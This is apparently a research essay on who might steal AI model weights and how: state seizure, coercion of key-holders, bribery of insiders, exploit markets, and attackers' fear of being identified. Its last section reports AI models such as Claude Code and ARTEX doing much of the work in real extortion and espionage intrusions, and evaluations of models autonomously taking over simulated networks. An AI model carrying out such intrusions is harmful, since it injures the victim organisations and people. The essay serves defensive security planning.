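The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and an official said a week later that the label still stood, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld this second designation two to one. The National Law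 Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the first statute covers sabotage by "an adversary", whereas the second covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, even with good intentions. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the whole federal government.

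Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed it in November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

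The demands in the California court's account concerned how the government could use Claude, not obtaining a copy of the weights. The Pentagon already had working models that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down, and Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked them. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon still depended on the company for newer models, because nobody can update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. The threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to seizure, since using the Act would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying a product on terms it had rejected.

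The case is therefore weak evidence that the US government would take a developer's weights, but better evidence of how fast a government can act. Anthropic had three days to answer the ultimatum, and the California court's judgment came six months later. Although a court can still cancel a designation after that long, it can't undo the theft of a model, because it can't retrieve every copy.

### Lawful oversight and hostile seizure

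A security plan has to consider what a government could do, whether or not it would be right to do it, so even a court with a valid warrant counts as an "attacker". RAND takes the same approach in its list of attack vectors, where the example of access that an organisation itself approves is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used to monitor internet traffic with a court's permission.

Oversight still differs from seizure, because a court order normally specifies what the state wants and the recipient can usually object before a judge. Neither protection applies when a soldier carries off a server. Oversight may also require much less than the weights, since a regulator can test a model on the developer's own machines. A developer can give its lawyers a procedure for answering valid orders and still design its systems so that no single employee can hand over the weights, even under threat.

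A system built for lawful access can also help a thief. In 2024, hackers that US officials linked to China broke into several US telecoms companies and reached systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. A special route for exporting weights to a government would be a similar target.

### When the developer's own state is the attacker

In its analysis of state attackers, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign country is trying to copy the weights in secret. RAND warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect the weights if they are based in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil.

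Many ordinary defences depend on the state being on the developer's side. A developer expects the police to come when somebody breaks into its data centre and the courts to punish an employee who steals. If the police themselves want to enter, guards may have to let them in. Since SL5 probably requires help from the national security community, a developer that feared its own government would have to turn to the organisations it wanted to keep out.

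The feasibility scores can therefore be too low for a domestic state. A foreign agency might have to bribe an engineer or place an agent at the company, and either attempt could fail. The developer's own government could arrest the engineer or send the company an order, and it might not need to hide what it was doing.

### Getting into the building

A limit on outgoing network data won't stop a thief who carries the weights out of a data centre. Even a model of several terabytes can fit on a single large data-centre drive. If the developer has encrypted the drive properly, the thief can't read it without the key. But RAND warns that encryption alone doesn't stop someone with physical access, who could leave behind a device that records passwords or copies data when a legitimate user logs in. In one of RAND's examples, thieves trying to steal hundreds of millions of pounds from Sumitomo Mitsui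 Bank posed as night cleaners at its London office and fitted keystroke recorders to the computers.

Some intruders use force. Robbers broke into a data centre in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers. It was the building's fourth break-in in two years. The robbers may only have wanted to sell the equipment. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

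RAND reports that almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 publicly reported American data breaches involved some physical element, though it cautions that its source may define "physical" differently. Physical theft carries a higher risk of arrest than remote hacking, and often heavier penalties. A military takeover would be relatively easy for a state's armed forces, but it would probably provoke serious retaliation.

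### Threatening the person with the key

Violence against cryptocurrency owners is useful for testing what encryption can protect, because many owners hold large sums behind strong encryption. Anyone with an owner's private key can spend the money, so criminals who can't break the encryption can threaten the owner instead. People in the industry call this a "wrench attack", after a cartoon about using a $5 wrench to get a password that expensive computers couldn't.

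*Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) identified 105 wrench attacks in press reports from December 2014 to October 2023. These included 38 burglaries, 24 kidnappings and 23 robberies, and six victims were murdered. The attackers got the cryptocurrency or the means to access it in 70 cases and failed in 29, a success rate of 71 percent where the outcome was known. In 30 cases they demanded the keys or the device that held them, not a payment.

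The team also interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 attacks. In one, acquaintances kidnapped and handcuffed the victim, then took a hardware wallet, a device that stores keys offline, where remote hackers can't easily reach them. Experience with security didn't seem to protect people, though ten interviews are too few to establish that.

The true success rate could be higher or lower than 71 percent, because newspapers prefer dramatic cases and victims had reported to the police only two of the 11 attacks described in the interviews. Attacks in the press data peaked at 25 in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin was very high. The Week's *'Wrench attacks' are targeting wealthy crypto moguls* describes the attacks as increasingly common.

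Force worked best when one person could hand over everything at once. Some attacks failed because the victim gave false details or had no money in the wallet. In two others, the victims made the transfer under duress but had time to stop it because the exchange held it for 24 hours. An AI developer can similarly make copying the weights require several people and take time. If one engineer can copy them alone, a kidnapper can obtain the same access as a malicious insider without finding somebody disloyal.

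An attacker can threaten someone who lives in another country. RAND mentions accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. An engineer may live safely in California while their parents live within reach of a hostile government or a local gang. The developer can't judge this risk from the engineer's own loyalty or place of work.

### Do only states have these powers?

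States have far more legal and physical reach than anyone else, and RAND thinks only they and exceptionally large criminal organisations could take over a facility by military force. This partly supports the objection that only powerful states have much of this reach, so a ranking of attackers already covers it and a profile need not list it separately.

But the wrench attackers were mostly criminals using ordinary violence, and RAND points out that even a minor criminal can find out where somebody lives and threaten to stab them. Ordekian and colleagues also found five attacks in India, Ukraine and Nigeria that involved corrupt police officers. The officers didn't have a state's budget or hackers, but they used its authority to take victims to police stations and extort cryptocurrency with false reports or accusations.

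Private companies can also obtain data through the courts. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in late 2025 to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Courts usually limit what the other side can do with such material, so this is much safer for the developer than theft. But it still allows an organisation without hackers or a police force to obtain data that a hacker would have to steal.

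Small states are the clearest exception to RAND's scale, where state resources such as legal cover first appear at OC4, alongside a large staff and budget. A small country with no hacking agency still has legal authority over any data centre on its territory and the staff who run it. If that data centre holds a complete copy of the weights, a few police officers might obtain what a much richer foreign agency would need months of hacking to get. They would have almost no power over a data centre across the border. A developer can remove this advantage by keeping full copies out of the country or by splitting the decryption keys between countries.

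## How does fear of being identified change what attackers do?

A government that sends police officers into a data centre can't hide who took the servers. It may go ahead anyway or prefer a slower method that nobody can trace. The choice depends partly on its *attribution sensitivity*, meaning how much it stands to lose if somebody identifies it, publicly or privately.

### A simple rule for choosing an attack

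Suppose an attacker goes ahead only if the expected gain is greater than the expected cost:

p × V > c + q × L

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of the prize, c is the cost of the attack, and q is the chance that somebody identifies the attacker. L is attribution sensitivity, which is what the attacker would lose if identified.

In an invented example, the prize is worth 100 and the attacker can choose between two methods that each cost 10. The noisy method works 50 percent of the time and gets the attacker identified 80 percent of the time. The quiet method works 20 percent of the time and gets the attacker identified 1 percent of the time. An attacker who would lose 10 if identified expects a net gain of 50 − 10 − 8 = 32 from the noisy method and 20 − 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 from the quiet one.

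| Loss if identified (L) | Net gain, noisy method | Net gain, quiet method | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 9.9 | Noisy |
| 38 | 9.6 | 9.6 | Either |
| 500 | −360 | 5 | Quiet |
| 2,000 | −1,560 | −10 | No attack |

These attackers could have exactly the same skill, money and tools, yet a defender would see different attacks from them, or none.

Better detective work also affects the two attackers differently. If the chance of tracing the quiet method rises from 1 to 5 percent, the attacker with 500 to lose now expects a net loss of 15 and gives up. The attacker with 10 to lose would still expect to gain 30 from the noisy method even if identification were certain.

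The rule assumes that attackers can estimate these chances and care only about the average result. A teenager who wants to show off may not calculate. The rule also applies to one attack at a time, but the risk of exposure adds up over many. If each operation independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing the attacker, an attacker who runs fifty has about a 40 percent chance of being exposed at least once. One exposure can also reveal other operations that share the same servers or tools, so an agency that runs hundreds of operations may have more to lose than a group that runs one.

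### Attackers who accept exposure

Lapsus$ was a loosely organised extortion group that attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies, starting in late 2021. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), it had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and several were juveniles. It relied heavily on tricking employees and getting in through telecoms companies and outsourcing firms, and didn't use novel zero-days. Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft, which RAND lists among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

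Lapsus$ made little effort to keep its attacks secret. It announced them on a public Telegram channel with tens of thousands of followers and polled those followers on whom to attack next. It also used Telegram to look for insiders at target companies. An intelligence service that wanted to stay anonymous couldn't have advertised for insiders like this, so Lapsus$'s low concern for exposure gave it a method that a more capable attacker might have had to rule out.

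Publicity also partly benefited the group. Security researchers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that attacking famous targets improved its reputation among other criminals. But its members had reason to hide their legal names, and the Board found that the wider set of groups it studied sometimes used anonymity services such as Tor. A single value for L therefore doesn't distinguish between exposing a group and exposing its members.

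Even arrest may not deter attackers much. The Board noted that several jurisdictions punish juveniles more lightly, which may encourage them to offend again. Lanterman (2023) reports that a court found that an 18-year-old from Oxford was a member of Lapsus$, and that he had leaked clips of an unreleased game while on bail.

North Korea has far greater resources but also seems willing to accept exposure. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on or about 21 February 2025. The FBI published it five days after the theft, while the thieves were still spreading the money across thousands of addresses. Exchanges can freeze stolen funds, so the thieves had reason to hide the money's path even if everybody knew who had taken it, and the laundering doesn't show that North Korea was worried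 about being named.

North Korea usually denies such thefts, so we have to infer that it accepts exposure, but the evidence is fairly strong. The United States had charged an alleged North Korean hacker in 2018 and sanctioned several of the country's hacking groups in 2019, so North Korea could expect to be accused again. It was already under heavy sanctions and had relatively little left to lose. It also stood to gain a lot. RAND cites a 2015 claim that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. If that is a yearly figure and is still roughly right, the Bybit theft was worth two to four years of spending before laundering costs.

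### Spies who withdraw after publicity

Other attackers retreat when exposed. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how several groups of intruders responded when security companies published reports on them. The operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying operation, dismantled it within an hour of a report by the Russian company Kaspersky. After Mandiant reported on a Chinese army unit it called APT1, the reported activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after publication. But the operators of NetTraveler moved their control servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

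Attackers who retreat quickly may not be afraid of being identified. Kaspersky's reports on two other operations, MiniDuke and Icefog, didn't name a suspect or even a country, yet the intruders withdrew. When a company publishes the details of an operation, other defenders can block its servers and malware, so the operation loses much of its value no matter who ran it.

Stealth is a similarly ambiguous sign of fear. An attacker with nothing to lose from being identified would still encrypt stolen files before sending them out, because encryption helps the files get past automatic checks. Altering the times recorded in a system's logs is harder and less common, and it mainly obstructs a later investigation. Rid and Buchanan suggest that such efforts can reveal fear of reprisal, although this kind of tampering also requires skill. A crude attacker may leave the logs alone because they don't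 care about being identified or because they don't know how to change the logs.

Published cases probably underrepresent the most cautious attackers. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### How reliably can victims identify an attacker?

Rid and Buchanan argue that identifying an attacker is a matter of degree. Investigators can often establish how an intruder got in, but they usually need more judgement to work out who gave the order and why. The clues include language settings, reused servers and working hours. When the United States charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, it noted that their control servers were active during business hours in Shanghai and went quiet at lunchtime.

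An attacker's mistakes are often the best evidence of who they are. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to turn on Tor before entering a chat system that the FBI had compromised, which revealed his internet address. He was later arrested.

How likely an attacker is to be identified also depends on the victim. A company relies largely on traces left on computers, while a government can also use intercepted calls and human sources. When intruders were stealing files from American defence and research networks in the late 1990s, US investigators checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable confidence.

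Investigators also tend to put more effort into investigating attacks that cause more damage. If the developer notices the theft, someone who steals highly valuable weights should expect a bigger investigation than someone who steals ordinary business files. So q can rise with V, although the simple rule treats them as independent.

An attacker can lower q by planting misleading evidence, known as a false flag. In February 2018, malware disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics. The malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, had features pointing to North Korean hackers. Kaspersky found that one apparently strong clue, a hidden record of the tools used to build the program, was a forgery that didn't match the rest of the code. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service over this and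 other attacks.

The deception delayed attribution to Russia but didn't prevent it. It also required people who knew what investigators would look for, so an agency can use skill to reduce the risk of exposure while still caring just as much about it. Attackers can also easily fake simpler clues, such as language settings and working hours. A developer that finds signs of a particular country in an intrusion should be slow to assume that the country is responsible.

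### Do accusations and sanctions deter attackers?

The risk of being identified deters only attackers who expect consequences. Rid and Buchanan warned that if governments name attackers and then do little, attackers may stop fearing exposure. Democratic governments, which answer to voters, could then worry more about being exposed than authoritarian ones do.

China's behaviour after the 2014 charges provides some evidence that public accusations can deter hacking. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The American security company FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, and Xi was also reorganising the military. American officials later accused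 China of breaking its promise.

Counting attributed attacks can also greatly exaggerate how much the threat of punishment helps the defender. In the invented example, when L rises from 10 to 500, the attacker switches to the quiet method but makes just as many attempts. The chance of identification falls from 80 to 1 percent, so attributed attacks almost disappear. The defender's actual gain is smaller, because each attempt's chance of success falls only from 50 to 20 percent.

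North Korea's record is less encouraging, since the Bybit theft came years after the charges and sanctions. Those measures may have prevented other thefts, but nobody can know what North Korea would have stolen without them. The same uncertainty applies to larger powers. In 2026 the FBI was still publishing warnings that named Russian intelligence services and a China-linked group, so years of accusations haven't ended their operations.

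Arrests can stop people even when the threat of arrest didn't deter them. Police eventually caught several members of Lapsus$, and by 2023 the group no longer seemed to be active under that name, but the Cyber Safety Review Board couldn't rule out that some members had joined other groups or adopted a new name. Governments can rarely arrest state hackers, who can stay in countries that won't extradite them.

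### When the prize is worth being caught

An attacker may accept a higher risk of being identified when the prize is larger. The attacker with 500 to lose chooses the quiet method when the prize is worth 100. If the prize is worth 1,500, the same attacker chooses the noisy method, because its expected net gain is 340 and the quiet method's is 285. The noisy method becomes the better choice when the prize exceeds about 1,317. A state that has spied cautiously for decades might similarly accept exposure to get a model that it expects to decide a war or an economic race.

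Exposure also does less harm to someone who steals model weights than to many spies. A spy who reads a ministry's email loses that access once the ministry finds out, but a thief with a complete copy of a model still has it after being discovered. The Bybit thieves similarly kept control of the money after the FBI named them.

However, the punishment may grow with the value of the model, since a government might retaliate far more severely for the theft of a decisive model than for the theft of ordinary trade secrets. Both methods in the example cost the same, so the choice between them depends only on the ratio of the prize (V) to the loss (L). The attacker prefers the noisy method once V is more than about 2.6 times L, and doubling both doesn't change that preference. More valuable models will therefore make states bolder only if they expect the response to grow more slowly than the value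 of the model, or don't expect a serious response at all.

This is a problem for any fixed score. RAND's feasibility scores combine ability and willingness in one number. They partly reflect the model's value, because RAND asked its experts what an attacker would do "when necessary to steal model weights", but they don't specify what that value is. If a score is low because attackers are unwilling, it could become out of date when the developer trains a better model, even if the attackers' abilities haven't changed.

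## Can attackers buy the capabilities they lack?

An attacker who fears being identified can sometimes pay someone else to take the risk, and can also buy skill and access. If an attacker could buy every other attribute in its profile, only budget would matter, and a defender could rank attackers by budget alone.

Ranking attackers by money works only if two attackers with the same budget can buy roughly the same things, and if prices are high enough for budgets to matter. If a useful bribe costs $200, almost any attacker can pay it, and the ranking will put some dangerous attackers near the bottom.

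### Ready-made access and hired hackers

An initial access broker breaks into company networks and sells that access to other criminals. The US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* describes one broker, Aleksei Volkov, whose customers included ransomware groups. He helped with dozens of attacks that caused more than $9 million in losses, and was sentenced to 81 months in prison in March 2026.

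When a victim paid the ransom, Volkov got a share. Such a deal may let a group with little cash pay for access from later income, which makes budget matter less. But it suits extortion better than espionage, because a thief who wants to keep a model and run it privately has no ransom to share.

Security companies that watch criminal forums usually report asking prices between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars for access to a network, which fits within RAND's OC2 budget of $10,000. These figures are rough, since buyers may pay a different price and the most valuable access may never appear on a forum. They also mostly concern ordinary companies, and a buyer may get only an ordinary employee's account, which has far less access than an attacker would need to copy model weights.

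Other sellers carry out the intrusion themselves. For their 2019 paper *Hack for Hire*, Ariana Mirian and colleagues posed as customers of 27 services that offered to break into email accounts. Only five attacked the test accounts. The Israeli private investigator Aviram Azari received more than $4.8 million over about five years for managing spying campaigns that used hackers in India. That sum covered many targets, so we can't work out the price of one intrusion from it. An American court sentenced Azari to 80 months in prison in 2023.

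### What a zero-day costs

Brokers who buy zero-days advertise very high prices. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a set of flaws that would give full control of an Android phone. More recently, according to SecurityWeek, the Russian broker Operation Zero has offered tens of millions of dollars for Android and iPhone exploits, which are code that makes use of flaws.

Court records from the case of Peter Williams show what one seller actually received. Williams was general manager of Trenchant, the part of the American defence contractor L3Harris that finds zero-days and builds hacking tools from them. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing at least eight components of these tools and selling them to a Russian broker, and was sentenced to 87 months in prison in February 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor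 Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his contracts at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million. That is about $160,000 per component, or up to $500,000 if the broker had paid in full.

Yet Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer* reports that Williams told the FBI just two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, and the court awarded a total of $11.3 million. So the tools have at least four possible values: what the thief received, what the broker promised, what the court awarded and what the thief thought they were worth.

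Some of the gap has ordinary explanations. Trenchant could sell a tool to several governments, whereas Williams was selling stolen goods and had few potential buyers. Advertised prices are also maximums for a complete, working attack on an up-to-date phone, and they help attract sellers. Nobody has published what the broker charged its customers, which is the price an attacker would have to pay.

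Even at face value, these prices mean criminals could afford some zero-days. A $160,000 component would use only a sixth of OC3's maximum budget. But the contracts also included regular payments for support after the sale. An exploit can stop working when the software changes, so the buyer may need the seller's continued help.

Buying Trenchant's tools also took more than money. The company sells to intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so Russia couldn't have ordered the tools from it at any price. Williams gave the Russian broker, Operation Zero, a way around that restriction. According to Lawfare, the broker claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) reports that it resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user".

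### One iPhone exploit kit, three very different users

Hacking tools can also spread from well-funded governments to criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three users in 2025. In February, a customer of a commercial surveillance company used part of it in highly targeted operations. By the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using the same tools against selected visitors to Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, criminals operating from China put the whole kit on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency from visitors with vulnerable iPhones.

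Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands but thinks the case suggests an active market for second-hand zero-day exploits. The *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), from the mobile security company iVerify, describes the kit as built by the United States, then leaked or stolen and resold. This is iVerify's own judgement, and Google's account doesn't confirm it.

If the criminals bought Coruna, they got skill they probably couldn't have developed themselves. But the kit worked only on iPhone software released up to December 2023, so by the time they used it, owners who had installed the updates were safe from it. A second-hand exploit may suit a thief who will take money from anybody, but it is much less useful against a particular AI developer that keeps its devices up to date.

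The criminals were also careless with the exploit kit. They once used a version meant for testing, which exposed the developers' internal names and helped Google study the kit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes similar differences among users of a second set of iPhone exploits. One group's software sometimes used the wrong exploit for the victim's phone. A customer of the Turkish surveillance vendor PARS Defense had a version that used the right one and was better hidden. Buying an exploit therefore doesn't give the buyer the skill to use it well, although a vendor may supply some of that skill too.

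### Bribing people who already have access

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase revealed that criminals had bribed support workers outside the United States to copy customer data. The criminals used the data to impersonate Coinbase staff and trick customers into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. Fortune (2025) reports that the theft affected more than 69,000 customers and that Coinbase estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million.

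The bribes seem to have been tiny by comparison. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit against TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employed some of the workers. The lawsuit alleges that the criminals paid $200 per photograph of a customer's account. White reports that support workers earned less than $5,000 a year, so 25 photographs would have earned a worker more than a year's pay.

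We should be careful with the $200 figure, because the lawsuit also alleges that one worker sometimes took 200 photographs in a day. That would have earned her $40,000, so perhaps the criminals didn't pay for every picture. The lawsuit also claims that workers recruited their colleagues and that some managers took part. TaskUs denies this and says it found only two employees who stole data.

The people behind the scheme appear to have been teenagers and people in their twenties from a loose criminal network, a background similar to Lapsus$'s. Many workers could already see the data and some were poorly paid, so the attackers didn't need a large budget or an exploit.

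But high pay doesn't rule out bribery. Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant while he was stealing from it, well above the $1.3 million he received from the broker. Trenchant put Williams in charge of its internal investigation into the leak, and fired one of his subordinates as a result. Williams kept selling even after the FBI had interviewed him.

### Insiders who refuse or report the offer

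Even a large bribe can fail. In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, travelled to the United States and offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million, equal to OC3's maximum budget, to install malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, Tesla told the FBI, and the employee later recorded meetings with Kriuchkov for investigators. The FBI arrested Kriuchkov that August, and he pleaded guilty the next year.

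In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, however, Nevo argued that the head of a leading AI company couldn't find 50 employees and be at least 98 percent sure that each wouldn't steal the weights. If they could, and gave all 50 permission to read the weights, a 98 percent chance for each employee would mean a 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, chance that none would steal them. He counted theft driven by extortion or ideology as well as bribery. The 98 percent figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the employees decide independently.

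An attacker who offers bribes faces a further problem, because an employee who refuses may report the offer. Suppose the attacker approaches employees one at a time until somebody accepts or reports it, and that one report ends the campaign. If each person accepts with probability *a* and reports with probability *r*, the chance that somebody among *n* employees accepts before anybody reports is

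a/(a + r) × [1 − (1 − a − r)^n].

The table assumes that each employee has a 2 percent chance of accepting.

| Chance that each employee reports the offer | 50 employees with access | 5 employees with access |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 10% |
| 2% | 44% | 9% |
| 20% | 9% | 6% |

Reporting of offers makes a big difference when the attacker has many people to approach. With only five, the attacker's chances are poor even if nobody reports an offer. A richer attacker can offer more, which may make each person more likely to accept, but can't increase the number of people able to copy the weights. An attacker can reduce the risk of a report by letting one accomplice recruit trusted colleagues, as the lawsuit alleges happened at TaskUs.

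### North Korea's hired workers

An attacker can also gain access by getting its own people hired, as North Korea does with its remote IT workers. Many of them mainly earn money for the government, but some have also stolen data or threatened to publish it unless they were paid.

North Korean remote workers often need help from people in the country where they claim to live. Christina Chapman, an American, helped North Koreans get jobs at more than 300 American companies and kept company laptops in her home so that the workers would appear to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. That year US prosecutors also said that people in another such scheme had accessed restricted technical data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

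An attacker who places a worker at an AI company avoids the risk that an employee will report a bribe, but needs people who can pass interviews and do the job, as well as false identities and accomplices. A new remote worker is also unlikely to start with permission to copy an AI model, so the attacker may have to wait for a promotion or find another way to get wider access.

### Trust, time and exposure

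Criminals have trouble buying from one another because neither side can go to court if the other cheats. A group with a good reputation may therefore be able to buy things that a richer newcomer can't. Sellers also try to prove that their goods are real. Catalin Dragomir, who sold access to a computer in an Oregon state government office, gave the prospective buyer samples of personal data from it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Romanian National Sentenced for Selling Access to Networks* (2026).

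Anyone who trades in this market may also be dealing with the police. Feras Albashiti sold access to the networks of at least 50 companies to an undercover officer in 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Jordanian Man Admits Selling Unauthorized Access to Computer Networks of 50 Companies* (2026). Georgia extradited him the next year. Buyers run the same risk, since a seller may be an informer or later cooperate with investigators. If each of five suppliers has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing the attacker, the chance that at least one does so is about 23 percent. An attacker that develops its own tools doesn't take this risk, so a cautious agency may avoid the market even when it could afford to buy.

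Attackers can sometimes buy access that would take years to earn. Williams had worked for an Australian intelligence agency from around 2007 and later rose to run Trenchant. The broker could pay someone who already had the access, but it had to find a person in the right position who was willing to sell. Otherwise, an attacker may need to spend years earning trust, as Jia Tan did.

Some attackers can also get software flaws without buying them. China's reporting rules, for example, can give its agencies newly found flaws for free. Nevo pointed out that a very capable attacker could also get a steady supply by hacking the systems researchers use to report flaws to software companies.

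### Which attributes have a price

| Attribute | Can money buy it? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Readily for common tasks, partly for rare ones | Using a tool well takes skill too; some sellers won't deal with some buyers |
| Persistence | Readily, as more attempts | Failures may alert the defender |
| Insider access | Partly; sometimes very cheaply | There may be few possible sellers, and any of them may report the offer |
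| Patience | Partly, by paying salaries or somebody already in place | Trust takes time, and the attacker must still be willing to wait |
| Legal and physical reach | Physical force partly; a state's legal authority not at all | Corrupt officials can misuse their authority, but only where they have it |
| Risk tolerance | Not at all | An attacker can hire people who accept more risk, but they may expose it |

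The objection that attackers can buy what they lack applies best to ordinary hacking skill. An attacker with enough money can buy access or tools, or pay for AI models that do some of the work, so a defender shouldn't assume that a rich but unskilled attacker will stay unskilled. Budget is less useful for predicting which attackers will get insider access. The $1 million Tesla offer failed, while Coinbase's attackers may have paid $200 a photograph. The difference came from who had access and how they responded.

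## Which attacker attributes does AI assistance change?

AI assistance has given small groups more skill and much more labour, and an attacker who can't afford to hire a hacker may be able to afford an AI model. AI assistance has also helped some attackers get inside companies by posing as ordinary job applicants. It does little to extend an attacker's legal or physical reach, and it affects risk tolerance only indirectly.

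### Skill and labour in real attacks

AI raises an attacker's skill when it does something the attacker doesn't know how to do, and saves labour when it does work the attacker could already do. Published cases often involve both.

In the best-known case, described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems, helped the criminal move through the victims' networks and sorted the stolen data. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000.

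*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes this criminal as having "limited technical skills". In its account, Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated and doesn't say that the criminal was unskilled. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one sophisticated person with AI agents could now do what once took a team, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. The campaign is therefore better evidence that AI can replace a team than that it can turn a novice into an expert.

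Anthropic's report includes a clearer case of low skill. A criminal in Britain sold ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200, with features that helped the ransomware evade security software. Anthropic inferred from the seller's use of Claude that they couldn't have written or debugged the encryption without it. The report doesn't name any victims, so we don't know how well the ransomware worked in practice.

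States also use AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used AI to spy on government agencies and technology companies. According to Jackson and colleagues, AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tactical operations with minimal human oversight. A state-sponsored group probably already had skilled hackers, so AI may mostly have saved them time.

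Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* illustrates the limits of AI assistance. In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control the traffic entering and leaving a network. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools, but got in through weak passwords on login pages that anyone on the internet could reach, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls.

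Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium, but the attacker still copied the complete database of login details in several victims' networks. When a plan didn't fit the network, however, the attacker couldn't adapt it, and according to their notes they repeatedly failed against systems that the victims had patched. AI had made this attacker much more productive but only somewhat more skilled. The attacker would probably have given up on an AI developer with competent basic security, as they did on other targets.

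Amazon learned all this because the attacker left the plans and stolen data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. More careful attackers are harder to study and may use the same models more effectively.

By late 2026, attackers could also download ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to software for breaking into networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* summarises an FBI notice of 13 November, which warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and small groups run several campaigns at once. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. Attackers took data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and reached more than 2,250 customer systems through a single backup service. The notice came out during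 a series of outages in the United States, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence has linked the outages to the tool.

None of these cases shows how the same people would have done without AI. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning novices to attempt the same tasks with or without a model and comparing the results. Tests of models working alone don't measure how much a model helps a novice, who may not know how to direct a capable model or recognize its mistakes.

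### How far models get without human help

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

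A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had solved Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial equipment that no model had solved before.

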